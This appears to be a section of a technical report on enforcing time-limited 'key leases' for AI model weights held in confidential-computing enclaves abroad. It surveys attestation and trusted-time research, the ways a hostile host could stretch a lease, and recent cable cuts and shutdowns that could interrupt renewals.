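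Someone who has extracted a chip's signing key can forge all of the evidence. The manufacturer can revoke that one chip, as Jegan, Cecchetti and Swift note in *Bellerophon*, but it has to learn of the theft first.

### Missed renewals as a sign of tampering

A missed renewal may be more informative than a successful one. Ibrahim, Sadeghi and colleagues (2016) used this idea in *DARPA* to build a protocol for networks of small devices such as sensors and factory equipment. They assume that an attacker who wants to open a chip and extract its secrets must first switch the device off or take it away, and then needs several hours to weeks.

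In DARPA (the name abbreviates "Device Attestation Resilient to Physical Attacks"), every device regularly sends a signed and dated heartbeat to all the others and logs the heartbeats it receives. The network's operator later collects the logs. A gap shows that a device was missing and might have been in somebody's laboratory. The longest absence that can go unnoticed is

$$t_{hb} + 2\delta_t + t_{tx}$$

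where $t_{hb}$ is the interval between heartbeats, $\delta_t$ the largest difference between two devices' clocks, and $t_{tx}$ the longest time a message takes to arrive. This total has to be shorter than the quickest physical attack. With heartbeats every ten minutes, clocks that agree to within a second and messages that take up to five seconds, a device could disappear for 607 seconds at most.

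Ibrahim and colleagues simulated the protocol with very slow radio links, and one round among 1,000 devices took about 13 seconds. They acknowledge that the protocol can't distinguish a captured device from a broken one or a lost message. They also found that each device needs a clock that its own software can't change. Otherwise malware could turn back the clocks on the other devices, which would then accept a late, forged heartbeat from a captured device as on time.

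SCAPI (Kohnhäuser, Büscher et al., 2017) shuts out absent devices instead of just recording their absence. *Scalable Attestation Resilient to Physical Attacks for Embedded Devices in Mesh Networks* (Kohnhäuser and Gabmeyer, 2017) describes a version in which one device acts as leader and issues a new secret group key every period. Other devices can get the new key only by showing that they have the current one. A device that is away for a whole period misses a key, so it can't get any later ones.

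This also cuts traffic, because SCAPI's messages per period grow linearly with the number of devices, while DARPA's grow with the square of that number. In simulation, a new key reached 500,000 devices in under 2.3 seconds. Each device holds both the current key and the next one, so the period can be at most half as long as the quickest physical attack. Otherwise, an attacker could extract a key that was still valid.

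The drawback is that a healthy device also gets locked out if it loses contact for one period. Kohnhäuser and Gabmeyer tested this with devices that moved at random and were often out of range of one another. With 60 devices, the first wrongful lockout came after 2.4 days on average. In a denser network it took 65 days. A data center has much better connections, but its link home is a single path that the host controls.

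Model weights get part of this protection automatically, because an enclave that loses power also loses its memory keys. The host can't take a server away for a week and bring it back with the model still loaded. But if someone extracts the server's signing key while it is away, its evidence will still look valid when it returns and requests a first key release. The key service should therefore do as SCAPI does and bar any machine that has been out of contact for longer than a short outage, until a person has found out why.

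SCAPI's leader election would defeat a key lease. In SCAPI, if the leader disappears, the remaining devices elect a new one, which protects the network against a broken leader. In a lease, the leader is the home key service. If the enclaves could elect a replacement, the host could cut the connection to the home key service and let the enclaves renew one another's leases.

Checking for absence also can't detect an attack on a machine that stays on. Ibrahim and colleagues exclude attacks that read a chip's secrets from outside while it runs, for example by measuring its power use, because they expect bystanders to notice the bulky equipment. In a data center that the attacker owns, nobody would report it.

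### Stopping one lease from serving two enclaves

A hostile host might try to get two working models from one lease, one to show the owner and one to use in private. The obvious way is to start the approved image twice. Both copies would pass attestation because both are genuine. But each generates its own key pair, and the lease contains only one public key, so the second copy would have to request its own lease.

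The key service then has to detect that it has already granted a lease. In Schambach and colleagues' design, the user uploads a policy with an identifier for each new VM, and the key service marks the VM and its GPUs as attested once they pass attestation. This is supposed to ensure that only one copy of the VM can run. They measured the design's speed but did not report trying to start a second copy.

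Copying a running enclave, including its private key, is harder. The host can copy the encrypted memory, but another processor can't read it because its memory keys are different. The exception is live migration, a feature of some confidential VM systems that moves a running VM to another machine in encrypted form. The owner's policy should reject any configuration that allows migration without the owner's approval.

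As a second safeguard, the service could put a new secret token in each extension, encrypted with the transport key, and ask for it at the next renewal. If there were two copies of an enclave, the first to renew would get the new token and the other would hold an old one. This applies SCAPI's technique to a single machine. Replies sometimes get lost, so the service would have to accept an old token occasionally, and two copies could take turns using that exception. A lease that needed the exception at every renewal should set off an alarm.

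### Models that run on several machines

A large model may need more than one enclave. The H200 GPU that Schambach and colleagues tested has 141 gigabytes of memory, so a trillion weights at one byte each nearly fill eight GPUs. Three trillion weights need 22 GPUs, which requires three eight-GPU servers. Each server has its own confidential VM and holds part of the model, so one renewal for the whole model involves three processor reports and 24 GPU reports.

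With a group lease, one of the three servers collects all 27 reports, and the service extends the lease only if every report passes. When the lease lapses, all three servers wipe their memory. The owner could instead give each server a separate lease. If the service refused to renew one, the model would still stop, because every answer needs all three parts of the model, but the other two servers would keep their parts in memory until their own leases ran out.

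The price is reliability. Suppose each of the 27 chips has a one in 1,000 chance of failing to produce a good report at any given renewal, independently of the others. The chance that at least one fails is

$$1 - 0.999^{27} \approx 2.7\%$$

With a renewal every ten minutes, or 144 a day, the group would fail nearly four times a day. If the faults were brief, a single retry would reduce this to about once in ten days, and a second retry to about once a year. Retries don't help if a GPU has broken down. The operator then has to replace it and get the owner's approval for the new one before the lease runs out, or the whole group stops.

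Someone also has to collect the reports. *On the Design and Security of Collective Remote Attestation Protocols* (2024) explains that checking many devices one at a time doesn't scale, and that collective protocols let a verifier check them efficiently. They can do this by combining the devices' answers on the way back, but the combined answer can hide which device failed. In Kohnhäuser and Gabmeyer's simulations, a yes or no for the whole network took less than two seconds even with millions of devices, while an exact list for 500,000 devices took more than 152 seconds. With 27 chips, the list takes almost no time, and the operator needs it to know which chip to replace.

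In *SECURETF* (2021), Quoc, Gregor and colleagues use a central service for a similar purpose. Their system runs Google's machine-learning software TensorFlow in enclaves on many machines, and adds machines as demand grows. They found that verifying every new machine through Intel's online service took too long, so their own service attests each one and gives it the keys it needs. That service can run in an enclave in the same cloud or on a server the user controls.

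For a key lease, a local service like this could collect and forward the evidence, but the home service would still have to sign the extension.

### How long a renewal takes, and how many a service must handle

Schambach and colleagues recently measured how long it takes to attest a confidential VM on an Intel server with one H200 GPU. Over 100 attestations, the average was 1.16 seconds, with a standard deviation of 0.03 seconds. Checking the application separately added 0.015 seconds.

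A real renewal would take longer, because the verifier in this test ran on the same machine as the enclave, Intel's certificates were already in local storage, and the software skipped some checks that it couldn't yet do on the pre-production hardware. Ritz reports a similar figure, about 1.5 seconds from a virtual machine's start to a usable result, but for a prototype that apparently did not use enclave hardware.

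Distance adds to the renewal time. Jegan and colleagues timed Intel's current attestation method at 132 milliseconds plus eight one-way trips across the network, in a test with small programs and no GPU. If a message takes 100 milliseconds to get from the data center to the home country, eight trips add 0.8 seconds. Adding Schambach and colleagues' figure brings the renewal to about two seconds. None of these tests included a server with eight GPUs, which would take longer if the GPUs produced their reports one after another.

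Jegan and colleagues' system, Bellerophon, avoids the trips. The user encrypts the program together with its secrets, so that only a genuine processor with the right firmware can decrypt them, and only after loading the package correctly. The processor's manufacturer supplies the decryption key in advance. No verifier has to be online when the program starts. Bellerophon took 27 milliseconds in the same test.

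This makes a big difference to a program that runs for a twentieth of a second, but very little to an enclave that renews every ten minutes, where it would save less than a second each time. Bellerophon also leaves no service that can refuse a request, and a lease depends on having one. Jegan and colleagues list this as a limitation, noting that the user can't decide at the last moment whether a program should run, and that changing the policy means preparing a new package and invalidating the old secrets.

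Bellerophon has its own expiry. The manufacturer replaces each machine's decryption key at fixed intervals, and a machine that misses the change can't open packages made for the next period. But this only affects programs that haven't started. The host can also freeze a machine to keep its old key in place, which gives an attacker more time to break it. As Jegan and colleagues say, a program that needs live permission can still request it after starting, which in effect restores the renewal exchange.

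The load on the home service is modest. If 10,000 enclaves each renew every ten minutes, the service handles

$$\frac{10{,}000}{600\ \text{s}} \approx 16.7\ \text{renewals per second}$$

or 1.44 million a day. Even if each one occupied the service for the full 1.16 seconds, it would have only about 20 in progress at a time. If every enclave is a server with eight GPUs, it has to check 150 signed reports a second, which is still a small job for a few ordinary servers.

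These figures assume the renewals are spread evenly. If all 10,000 enclaves requested renewal at once, a service that could handle only 20 at a time would need almost ten minutes to process them, so the random delays in the pseudocode are essential. A long outage can synchronize the renewals again, so the service also needs spare capacity.

Checking the status of every GPU's certificate would also require 133 queries a second to NVIDIA. The service could query far less often by storing each answer for an hour, but a chip might then keep renewing for up to an hour after NVIDIA revoked it.

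## Telling time on a machine the host controls

When the owner stops renewing a lease, the weights stay usable abroad until the enclave detects that the lease has expired. To do that, the enclave has to read a clock in a machine that belongs to the host. If the host could slow that clock to a hundredth of its proper speed, a 24-hour lease would last 100 days, even with valid signatures and a correctly working expiry check.

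An enclave protects memory but doesn't automatically protect time. Processors keep time with a time stamp counter, a register that goes up at a fixed rate, often billions of times a second. Intel SGX, an older technology that protects a single program instead of a whole virtual machine, leaves this counter outside the protected area, as Bettinger, Ben Mokhtar and Simonet-Boulogne (2025) explain in *An Open-source Implementation and Security Analysis of Triad's TEE Trusted Time Protocol*. The host can change the counter whenever it interrupts the enclave. The confidential VMs that serve AI models can have a better clock, but most research on trusted time concerns SGX and shows what goes wrong without such a clock.

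### The safe expiry rule

Timed leases go back to Gray and Cheriton's *Leases* (1989), which used them to let workstations keep copies of files from a shared server. In *T-LEASE* (2021), Trach, Faqeh and colleagues adapted them to enclaves whose host may tamper with the clock. They point out that a lease requires knowing only how much time has passed, not the date. The home service should therefore state both the lease's length and its expiry date in each extension.

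The enclave then has to decide when to start counting. Suppose it sends its evidence at time $s$, the service grants a lease of length $L$ at time $g$, and the reply arrives at time $r$. The owner expects the lease to end by $g + L$. If the enclave started its timer when the reply arrived, the lease would end at $r + L$, and the host could delay this by holding the reply back. With 24-hour leases, the host could hold the reply until just before the previous lease ran out, and the new lease could then end almost 48 hours after the service granted it.

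If the timer starts when the enclave sends its evidence, the lease ends at $s + L$. The service can't grant a request before the enclave has sent it, so $s \le g$ and the lease always ends on time. If the host delays the reply, it only shortens the lease.

The enclave must also allow for a slow clock. If its clock can lose at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the true time, counting off $T$ seconds takes at most $T/(1-\varepsilon)$ real seconds. The enclave should therefore stop when

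$$\text{time counted since } s \;\ge\; L(1-\varepsilon)$$

An error of 100 parts per million over 24 hours is

$$86{,}400\ \text{s} \times 0.0001 = 8.64\ \text{s}$$

so the enclave stops 8.6 seconds early by its own clock. The Network Time Protocol (NTP), which most computers use to set their clocks, tolerates a drift of 15 parts per million, or 1.3 seconds a day. Neither figure matters to a lease that lasts hours.

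A host that deliberately slows the enclave's clock to half speed makes a 24-hour lease last 48 hours. Trach and colleagues considered an attacker who could change either side's clock speed by up to 50 percent. Using a model checker, a program that searches every possible state of a small model, they found that the service had to reserve three times the length of the enclave's lease. The factor is $1.5/0.5$ because the service's clock could run at 1.5 times normal speed while the enclave's ran at half speed. No margin is large enough if the host can stop the enclave's clock altogether.

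### Asking another clock for the time

An enclave without a trustworthy counter could ask a time server over the internet. In NTP, the client notes when it sends its question ($T_1$) and receives the answer ($T_4$), and the server notes when it receives the question ($T_2$) and replies ($T_3$). The client then corrects its clock by

$$\theta = \frac{(T_2 - T_1) + (T_3 - T_4)}{2}$$

This formula assumes that messages take equally long in both directions. If the host holds the answer back for ten minutes, $T_4$ is ten minutes later and the client sets its clock five minutes slow. A signature doesn't prevent this, because the delayed message is genuine. The client could reject slow answers, but it needs a reliable local clock to identify them.

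Anwar and Srivastava note in *Applications and Challenges in Securing Time* that some defenses query many time servers and assume that at least half of the servers and connections are honest. An attacker at the gateway can delay all the answers, and a host controls the gateway of its own data center. A signed time message proves that the stated time has been reached, but not how long ago.

Intel once offered SGX programs a "trusted time" function that read a clock in a separate management processor. The operating system carried the encrypted messages between the program and that processor, so it could delay them. Anwar and Srivastava delayed each message by a random amount of up to one second and built up an error of several seconds. Intel removed the function from its Linux software kit in 2020 without giving an official reason, according to *T3E* (Hamidy, Philippaerts and Joosen, 2023).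 The paper suggests that one cause may have been that servers don't use the management processor.

The removal also undercut *TimeSeal*, which built on the function by adding counting threads inside the enclave. *Securing Time in Untrusted Operating Systems with TimeSeal* (2019) reports sub-millisecond resolution, compared with one second for Intel's function, and errors limited to milliseconds when the operating system interfered.

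T3E uses the clock in a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip that many computers already have. Hamidy and colleagues found that getting a signed reading took 30 to 402 milliseconds on average, depending on the machine and the signature type. The host can delay these readings too, so T3E limits how many times a program can use each reading before it has to wait for the next. The limit is the average time between readings divided by the average time one operation takes. If a reading takes 230 milliseconds and an operation one millisecond, the limit is 230 uses.

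This works for a busy program, which soon halts if a reading is delayed. But a model server that checks its lease once per batch and handles one batch a minute could run on a single reading for almost four hours. The chip's owner can also misconfigure its clock to run up to 32.5 percent off, and a clock that slow could stretch a 24-hour lease to 35.6 hours.

### Clocks kept by several enclaves

An SGX enclave can read the counter directly on newer processors and can detect that the host has interrupted it, but it can't tell how long the interruption lasted. T-Lease therefore requires the enclave to renew after every interruption, and the whole renewal has to fit between two interruptions. *Triad* (Fernandez, Brito and Fetzer, 2023) found that the longest uninterrupted period on a machine tuned to avoid interruptions was about 1.58 seconds. A full renewal from another continent takes roughly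 two seconds, so the enclave could never complete one on that machine.

Triad instead uses three enclaves on different machines that keep time together. After an interruption, an enclave treats its own clock as unreliable and gets the time from the others. If the host has interrupted all three at once, they get the time from an outside server. In one test run, the three clocks had average errors below half a millisecond, and the largest error was 28 milliseconds. Fernandez and colleagues did not test the system under attack.

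Bettinger and colleagues couldn't obtain Triad's code, so they wrote their own version and attacked it. Without interference, its clocks drifted by about 110 to 210 parts per million, or up to 18 seconds a day. By selectively delaying messages while one enclave was calibrating its clock, they made that clock lose 91 milliseconds every second. At that rate, a 24-hour lease would last 26.4 hours. They could also make a clock run fast, and the error spread to the honest enclaves because Triad follows the fastest clock. A fast clock is only a nuisance for a lease, since it stops the model early.

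Their successor protocol, *TriHaRd* (Bettinger, Ben Mokhtar and colleagues, 2025), lets enclaves compare clocks but not copy the time from one another. An enclave can give out the time only if its clock agrees with an outside server and with enough of the other enclaves. It must also repeat the comparison with the other enclaves every second or two, even if it is not interrupted. Clocks that were not attacked stayed within one millisecond of the reference and ran at the right speed to within 0.3 parts per million. An attacked clock stayed within 130 microseconds but was available only 60 percent of the time.

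TriHaRd's results are good, but it assumes the attacker controls fewer than half of the machines. A host that owns the data center controls all of them. The developer could place the other enclaves elsewhere, but then an outage that blocked renewals would also cut off the shared clock. TriHaRd also contacts its outside time server every minute or so. Such a time service is better suited to a company that distrusts a few of its servers than to a developer that distrusts the whole data center.

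### Protected counters in confidential VMs

Confidential VMs on recent AMD and Intel processors avoid much of this trouble because the hardware protects the counter. AMD's version, Secure TSC, is an optional feature of SEV-SNP, its technology for confidential VMs. Dadhania (2023) explains in *Secure TSC for AMD SEV-SNP guests* that without this feature, the hypervisor controls the guest's counter and could make time run backwards or absurdly fast, or keep the guest from making progress. With it, the hypervisor can't alter the counter's settings after launch, according to Dadhania's *x86/sev*, a set of changes to Linux. The VM gets those settings from AMD's security processor over an encrypted channel. A related change to *x86/sev* makes the VM shut down if the hypervisor intercepts its reads of the counter. The owner's approved image should refuse to run a lease when Secure TSC is off.

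Intel's equivalent technology, TDX, always includes a protected counter. Nakajima, an Intel engineer, told Linux developers that the VM's time offset is in memory the host can't access, and that entry to the VM fails if the host has changed the processor's clock adjustment.

The host still chooses the counter's speed when it creates the VM. The TDX specification, which Gleixner quotes in the same discussion, allows frequencies from 100 megahertz to 10 gigahertz. If the enclave's program assumed 2.5 gigahertz and the host chose 100 megahertz, a 24-hour lease would last 25 days, so the program has to get the actual frequency from the protected hardware or firmware. On AMD systems, QEMU, a program for launching virtual machines, also lets the host set the frequency at launch.

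Even a frequency reported in good faith can be wrong. Linux developers found that the figure Secure TSC guests relied on was typically about 0.2 percent off, and corrected the calculation in *x86/sev* (2025). That error adds up to 173 seconds a day, 20 times the 8.6 seconds worked out above, but would still be small enough to cover with a margin.

Protecting the counter from software doesn't protect the oscillator that drives it, usually a quartz crystal. *SoK* (Nasrullah and Anwar, 2025) describes how someone with physical access can change a crystal's frequency without leaving a digital trace. Its example is industrial sabotage, but a host also has physical access to its own servers.

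Renewals can reveal a clock that is already slow. If the home service includes its own signed time in every renewal, the enclave can compare the time elapsed between two renewals with the time on its own counter. The host can hide a difference only by delaying messages. If the enclave rejects exchanges that take more than ten seconds, the host can hide at most 20 seconds across two exchanges, or about 0.02 percent of a day. But the host can wait to slow the clock until it has cut the connection, after which no more signed times arrive for comparison.

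### Pauses, snapshots and restarts

Cohere's *Security Model* acknowledges that whoever operates the infrastructure can stop or restart the protected environment. Suppose the host pauses a confidential VM with one hour left on its lease and resumes it a month later. A program that subtracts one from a countdown every second it runs would still show an hour left. A protected counter keeps counting during the pause, so the enclave will detect that the lease has expired as soon as it checks. The enclave should therefore always calculate the remaining time from the counter.

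After a pause, the program must check its lease before doing any other work. If the host pauses the machine just after a lease check, the program resumes at the next instruction and starts a batch of requests under a lease that may have expired weeks ago. Trach and colleagues closed this gap with an Intel feature that undid the work if an interruption came between the check and the output, but Bettinger and colleagues list that feature as deprecated. A model server that already checks its lease before each batch can get nearly the same protection by checking again before it sends the answers and discarding them if the second check fails. If the host pauses the machine after the second check, the server would send at most one batch of answers after the lease expires.

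If the counter jumps without explanation, the enclave should also renew its lease before it continues, even if the lease has time left. TriHaRd raises an alarm if the counter jumps by more than 100 microseconds during an interruption. A large model server would need a higher limit, perhaps a second, to avoid false alarms. While the machine is paused, it can't run code to wipe its memory.

Snapshots are less of a threat to a timed lease. The host can save an ordinary virtual machine's memory and restore it later, but SEV-SNP and TDX are designed to prevent host software from putting old contents back into an enclave's memory. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *Intel Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)*, hosts must turn off hibernation before they can use TDX. If a host did restore an older state, the enclave would go back to an older lease with an earlier expiry, which wouldn't help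 the host unless the counter was set back too.

The counter may restart from zero after a reboot, so an expiry recorded in counter ticks before then is unreliable. A restarted enclave needs a new key release anyway, so an enclave should keep its lease only in memory and never accept one saved before a restart.

### Leases counted in work

The owner can avoid relying on a clock by limiting how much the enclave does. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, worked out such a scheme to make smuggled AI chips useless. Under "offline licensing", which is based on earlier proposals by Aarne et al. and Kulp et al., a chip works only while it has an unused license from a regulator.

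Each license is a small signed file containing a chip's identifier, a license number and an allowance. When the chip starts, its firmware checks the signature and the identifier, and accepts the license only if its number is higher than any the chip has already used. It records the number, adds the allowance to a meter, and counts the meter down as the chip runs. When the meter reaches zero, the chip halts and looks for another license. Switching the chip off forfeits any remaining allowance.

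Petrie measures the allowance in clock cycles, because every AI chip can count them and they are the closest stand-in for time in use. His example license permits $10^{15}$ cycles, which last 5.8 days on a chip running at two billion cycles a second. Because the scheme counts cycles rather than calculations, an idle chip would presumably use up its license as fast as a busy one. Slowing the chip's clock makes the license last longer but doesn't give the host more computation, since the chip does proportionally less work per second.

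Reuse is harder to prevent. The record of used licenses has to survive a power cut, and the host must not be able to reset it. Petrie suggests keeping the record in tiny fuses that the chip can burn but not restore, though there may be only tens or hundreds to spare. If each license used one fuse, 100 licenses of 5.8 days would last about 19 months. Alternatively, the chip could send the regulator a random number at startup and wait for a signed answer, much like the renewal exchange for a key lease. This also prevents owners from stockpiling licenses, which the offline version allows. Petrie thinks a firmware prototype would take about three months, but warns that physical attacks could defeat it.

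*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) combines periodic authorization of chips with remote attestation, location checks and chips that lock themselves when tampered with. According to the paper, these measures would reduce the number of working smuggled chips but not stop smuggling entirely. The Weight Custody Manifest has since applied renewable permission to the model instead of the chip. That permission must be renewed by a deadline rather than after a set amount of work.

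For model weights, the natural unit is the token, the fragment of a word that a language model reads or writes. The enclave would subtract tokens from a budget before each batch, and each renewal would refill the budget to a fixed level, so unused tokens couldn't pile up. Restoring an old snapshot would be more dangerous here than with a timed lease, because it would put tokens the enclave had already used back in the budget.

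Suppose a server handles 10,000 tokens a second at full load, or 864 million a day. The owner could give it a 24-hour lease, a budget of 864 million tokens, or both, in which case the model stops when either runs out. If a long outage begins just after a renewal, the results are:

| During the outage | 24-hour lease | Token budget | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server runs at full load | Stops after 24 hours | Stops after 24 hours | Stops after 24 hours |
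| Server runs at a quarter of full load | Stops after 24 hours | Stops after 4 days | Stops after 24 hours |
| Host pauses the server for three days | Refuses to work on resuming | Still has its whole budget | Refuses to work on resuming |
| Host halves the speed of the enclave's clock, at full load | Stops after 48 hours | Stops after 24 hours | Stops after 24 hours |
| Host leaves the server idle and attacks its memory | Ends after 24 hours | Never ends | Ends after 24 hours |

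The last row is the main argument against using a budget alone. A host that wants to extract the weights can leave the model idle, and the readable weights stay in memory as long as the power is on. A budget also lets a thief save the model for a few valuable questions a day for years.

Combining the two limits allows a compromise that neither offers alone. With a three-day lease and one day's worth of tokens, an honest operator could keep running through a three-day outage at a third of its normal load, perhaps by serving only its most important customers. A thief would get at most a day's output, but would have three days to attack the memory.

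## Outages that would interrupt renewal

An owner who grants three-day leases needs to know how often an honest data center would be out of contact for three days. Renewals can be delayed or fail if the connection home slows down or drops completely, or if the home key service stops responding.

A slower connection should do no harm, because renewals are small and can wait. A server with eight GPUs sends nine signed reports each time. Even if the reports and their certificates came to 100 kilobytes, 10,000 servers renewing every ten minutes would send only

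$$\frac{10{,}000 \times 100\ \text{kB}}{600\ \text{s}} \approx 1.7\ \text{MB per second}$$

or about 13 megabits per second. Cloudflare's *Online outages* (2025) gives 25 megabits per second as the normal median speed at du, an internet provider in the UAE, so one good home connection could carry renewals for all 10,000 servers.

Network delays would have to be extreme to interrupt renewal. The renewal exchange takes about two seconds, including eight network trips of a tenth of a second each. The strictest limit so far is the ten seconds an enclave allows when it checks its clock against the home service. Each trip would have to take about 1.1 seconds to reach that limit.

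A lease should therefore lapse only if the key service fails or the connection fails completely. Recent outages support this, except at data centers that depend on a single supplier for their connection.

### Cable cuts in the Red Sea

Most internet traffic between Europe and East Asia travels on cables that pass through the strait at the southern end of the Red Sea, according to The Wall Street Journal's *Red Sea Conflict Threatens Key Internet Cables*. Twice recently, several of these cables broke at the same time.

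Three cables were cut on February 24, 2024: AAE-1, Europe India Gateway (EIG), and one called both Seacom and TGN-Eurasia. Stronge (2024), in *What We Know (And Don't) About Multiple Cable Faults*, explains that some accounts counted four because of the double name. Madory, in *What Caused the Red Sea Submarine Cable Cuts?*, worked out the times from disruptions on networks that used the cables. Seacom failed at about 09:46 UTC and AAE-1 about five minutes later. EIG had been out of service since an earlier cut in December, so the new damage made little difference.

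In *Red Sea cable cuts’ impact was ‘severely underestimated’*, Wooden (2024) reports that the network operator HGC estimated that 25 percent of traffic was affected, while its competitor RETN later said that close to 70 percent of the data flow between Europe and Asia had suffered. Neither company could see all the traffic, and RETN based its figure on its own network and on feedback from internet providers in Southeast Asia.

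Service immediately got worse in India, Pakistan and parts of East Africa, but no country lost its connection, Madory told The Wall Street Journal. His data show that the UAE stayed online because other carriers took over. When AAE-1 failed, one of the routes to Etisalat, a large Emirati provider, lost the carriers Arelion and NTT. Telecom Italia and Singtel replaced them, and Lumen took on more of the traffic.

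Madory found that King Abdulaziz City for Science and Technology, a Saudi research institution, had a route that relied entirely on the carrier Tata. That route disappeared from the internet at 09:46, when Seacom failed. An enclave behind it would have lost contact with its key service while most of Saudi Arabia was still online. Whether a cable cut slows renewals or stops them can therefore depend on the data center's contracts with carriers.

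*Navigating Hostile Waters* (Mauldin, 2026), an analysis for the telecommunications research company TeleGeography, reports that cable repairs took six months. A repair ship needs a permit to enter the waters where the fault is, and it has to stay still while it works. Yemen's Houthi authorities required permits while they were firing at ships in the same waters.

The leading explanation is that one of those attacks caused the cuts by accident. Houthi missiles hit the cargo ship *Rubymar*, whose crew dropped anchor and abandoned it. The ship drifted, probably dragging its anchor across the cables, and sank on March 2. The Houthi-run telecommunications ministry denied involvement. Mauldin treats the anchor as the established cause, but nobody had confirmed it when Madory wrote.

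The SEA-ME-WE 4, IMEWE and FALCON cables failed in September 2025, and EIG failed again, according to the network monitoring company ThousandEyes. *Submarine cable cuts at Jeddah impact connectivity in the Indian subcontinent* (Bhatia, 2025) reports that delays between Europe and India jumped at 22:30 UTC on September 5. Microsoft said its own disruption began at 05:45 the next morning. On one path Bhatia traced, traffic from Europe to India crossed the Atlantic to Washington, continued to Los Angeles and then crossed the Pacific.

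Cloudflare measured the effect in the UAE on September 6. At du, median latency (the delay before an answer arrives) rose from 30 to over 60 milliseconds, and median bandwidth fell from 25 to as little as 9.8 megabits per second. Etisalat's traffic dropped by up to 28 percent. Latency rose by about 20 percent between New Delhi and London and 30 percent between Bombay and Frankfurt. Cloudflare's private network between the same cities didn't slow down.

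When cables in the Red Sea were cut, Microsoft rerouted its Azure traffic, which slowed it but did not interrupt it, according to SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft warns of latency as Red Sea cable cuts disrupt internet* (2025). By September 7, Microsoft considered the issues resolved but warned that undersea repairs would take time (The Maritime Executive, *Subsea Cable Cuts in Red Sea Increase Data Delays*, 2025). If every trip across the network had taken twice as long, a two-second renewal would have taken about three seconds, and no lease would have lapsed.

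Repairing three of the four cables took five months, and the fourth was still out of service in March 2026, according to Mauldin.

The cause remains in dispute. Cloudflare reported that the damage occurred in Yemeni waters, which weakens an earlier argument against a Houthi attack. Early reports had placed the damage near Jeddah, and an attack there seemed unlikely because, as The Maritime Executive noted, the area is roughly 400 nautical miles from Houthi territory. *Red Sea cable cuts disrupt internet in Asia, Middle East* (Gambrell, 2025) reports that Yemen's internationally recognized government blamed the Houthis, who have previously denied attacking cables. The International Cable Protection Committee's early analysis suggested that an ordinary ship had dragged its anchor.

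Gulf News (2025) lists three more faults on the region's cables between these two events. AAE-1 broke again in December 2024 and was out for about four months, and another fault on the same cable, off Qatar, took two weeks to fix. The PEACE cable broke in March 2025 and was repaired in three weeks. In practice, a lease has to last only until traffic is rerouted, although one that covered the full repair time would need to run for half a year.

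### The Iran war and the Gulf's connections

The Iran war has made it more likely that a Gulf state will lose several routes at once. Every cable through the Strait of Hormuz runs through Omani waters, because the operators wanted to avoid Iran's, and this packs them closely together. Mauldin nevertheless finds that no Gulf state he examined relies entirely on undersea cables:

- The UAE has land connections to its neighbors, and most of its undersea cables come ashore at Fujairah, outside the strait on the Gulf of Oman.
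- Saudi Arabia gets the vast majority of its international bandwidth from cables on its Red Sea coast.
- Bahrain, Kuwait and Qatar have land connections to Saudi Arabia, and Kuwait also has one to Iraq.

Ynet's *Iran-linked ships spotted hovering over subsea internet cables after threats, report says* (2026) states instead that Iraq, Kuwait, Bahrain and Qatar depend completely on the cables under the strait. Mauldin's account is more convincing for Kuwait, Bahrain and Qatar because it names their land routes. He warns that these routes may be too small to carry all the traffic if the cables fail. But almost any of them could carry the 13 megabits per second of renewal traffic, as long as the operators gave it priority.

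Fujairah's position is less of an advantage if somebody targets cables in the Gulf of Oman. In October 2026, four Iran-linked vessels lingered above cables there, according to a Financial Times report that Ynet summarizes. A fishing boat stayed over EIG and the Transworld cable for five days, and a tanker circled the route of the unfinished 2Africa cable for more than four hours. Windward, the maritime intelligence company that tracked the vessels, thinks they may have been mapping the cables or placing explosives. Iran had repeatedly threatened to attack cables and data centers in the region, but Ynet's report mentions no damage.

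Repairs could also be slow. The Emirati company e-Marine repairs cables in the Gulf, and in March only one of its five ships was inside the strait. In May, after Iran's military spokesman announced fees on internet cables, Windward said the large cable company Alcatel Submarine Networks had paused all its repairs in the region. It said new faults might therefore become permanent. Alcatel had not responded to The National (2026), which reported the claim. Windward also called the Gulf the main remaining data link between Europe and Asia, but Mauldin says cables between the two continents stay at least about 900 miles from the strait.

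New cable routes will take longer too. The German Marshall Fund's *Stuck in Hostile Waters* reports that Meta suspended work on the 2Africa cable in mid-March, and that there had been no known deliberate attack on a cable during the war at that point.

Cables elsewhere in the region did fail in 2026. Syria's state telecom company blamed sabotage for damage to its cable to Egypt in June, which severely disrupted internet service (Telecompaper, *Syria blames sabotage for subsea cable disruption*). The operator moved traffic to a cable to Cyprus and a land line through Turkey, according to the Russian technology site ServerNews. In November, cable faults slowed connections in Pakistan (Combs, 2026, *Pakistan internet problems related to subsea cable faults, telecoms authority says*). In both countries, renewals would probably have taken longer but continued.

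So far, the war has done more damage to data centers than to cables. The March strikes hit two of the three groups of data centers in Amazon's UAE cloud region, according to *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* (Christian, 2026). At the end of April, Amazon said the region still could not reliably support its customers' applications, and its services there were still disrupted in September, according to The Straits Times. A longer lease wouldn't have kept a model running in the damaged buildings, because any server that lost power would have needed a new key release.

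### Whole countries offline

The longest recent loss of connection in the region was deliberate. Iran's government cut the country off on February 28, 2026, as military strikes on it escalated, and traffic fell to well under 1 percent of its previous level (Cloudflare's *Shutdowns, power outages, and conflict* (2026)). The government began to restore access on May 26, after 88 days. The next day, traffic was back to 40 percent of its pre-shutdown level (Ohlsen's *Natural disasters and government interference* (2026)).

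Other governments have ordered shorter shutdowns. Afghanistan went completely offline for 47 hours in September 2025, two weeks after the Taliban started blocking fiber connections in some provinces to "prevent immorality". The Republic of Congo was offline for about 60 hours around its presidential election in March 2026. Uganda cut off public internet access before its January 2026 election and kept traffic near zero for a little over four days.

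Accidents on this scale mostly affect places with few cables. A fault on the West Africa Cable System reduced the Republic of Congo's traffic by up to 82 percent for 63 hours in January 2026. In June, a fiber cut took Karib Cable, one of Saint Lucia's largest providers, offline for about 20 hours.

The cable fault in Congo falls between a slow connection and none at all. An enclave there would have had to compete with a whole country for the remaining capacity. With a retry every two minutes, it would have made 90 attempts in three hours. Even if each attempt had only a 5 percent chance of success, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success would be

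$$1 - 0.95^{90} \approx 99\%$$

so a lease of several hours might have been enough to survive the 63-hour fault.

An accident is unlikely to take the UAE offline the way it can a small island, because it would have to break both the cables at Fujairah and the land routes. But a government could filter the traffic on every route, and having more cables would not prevent that. In Iran, networks continued to announce their addresses to the rest of the internet, which suggests that the authorities filtered the traffic instead of disconnecting the lines.

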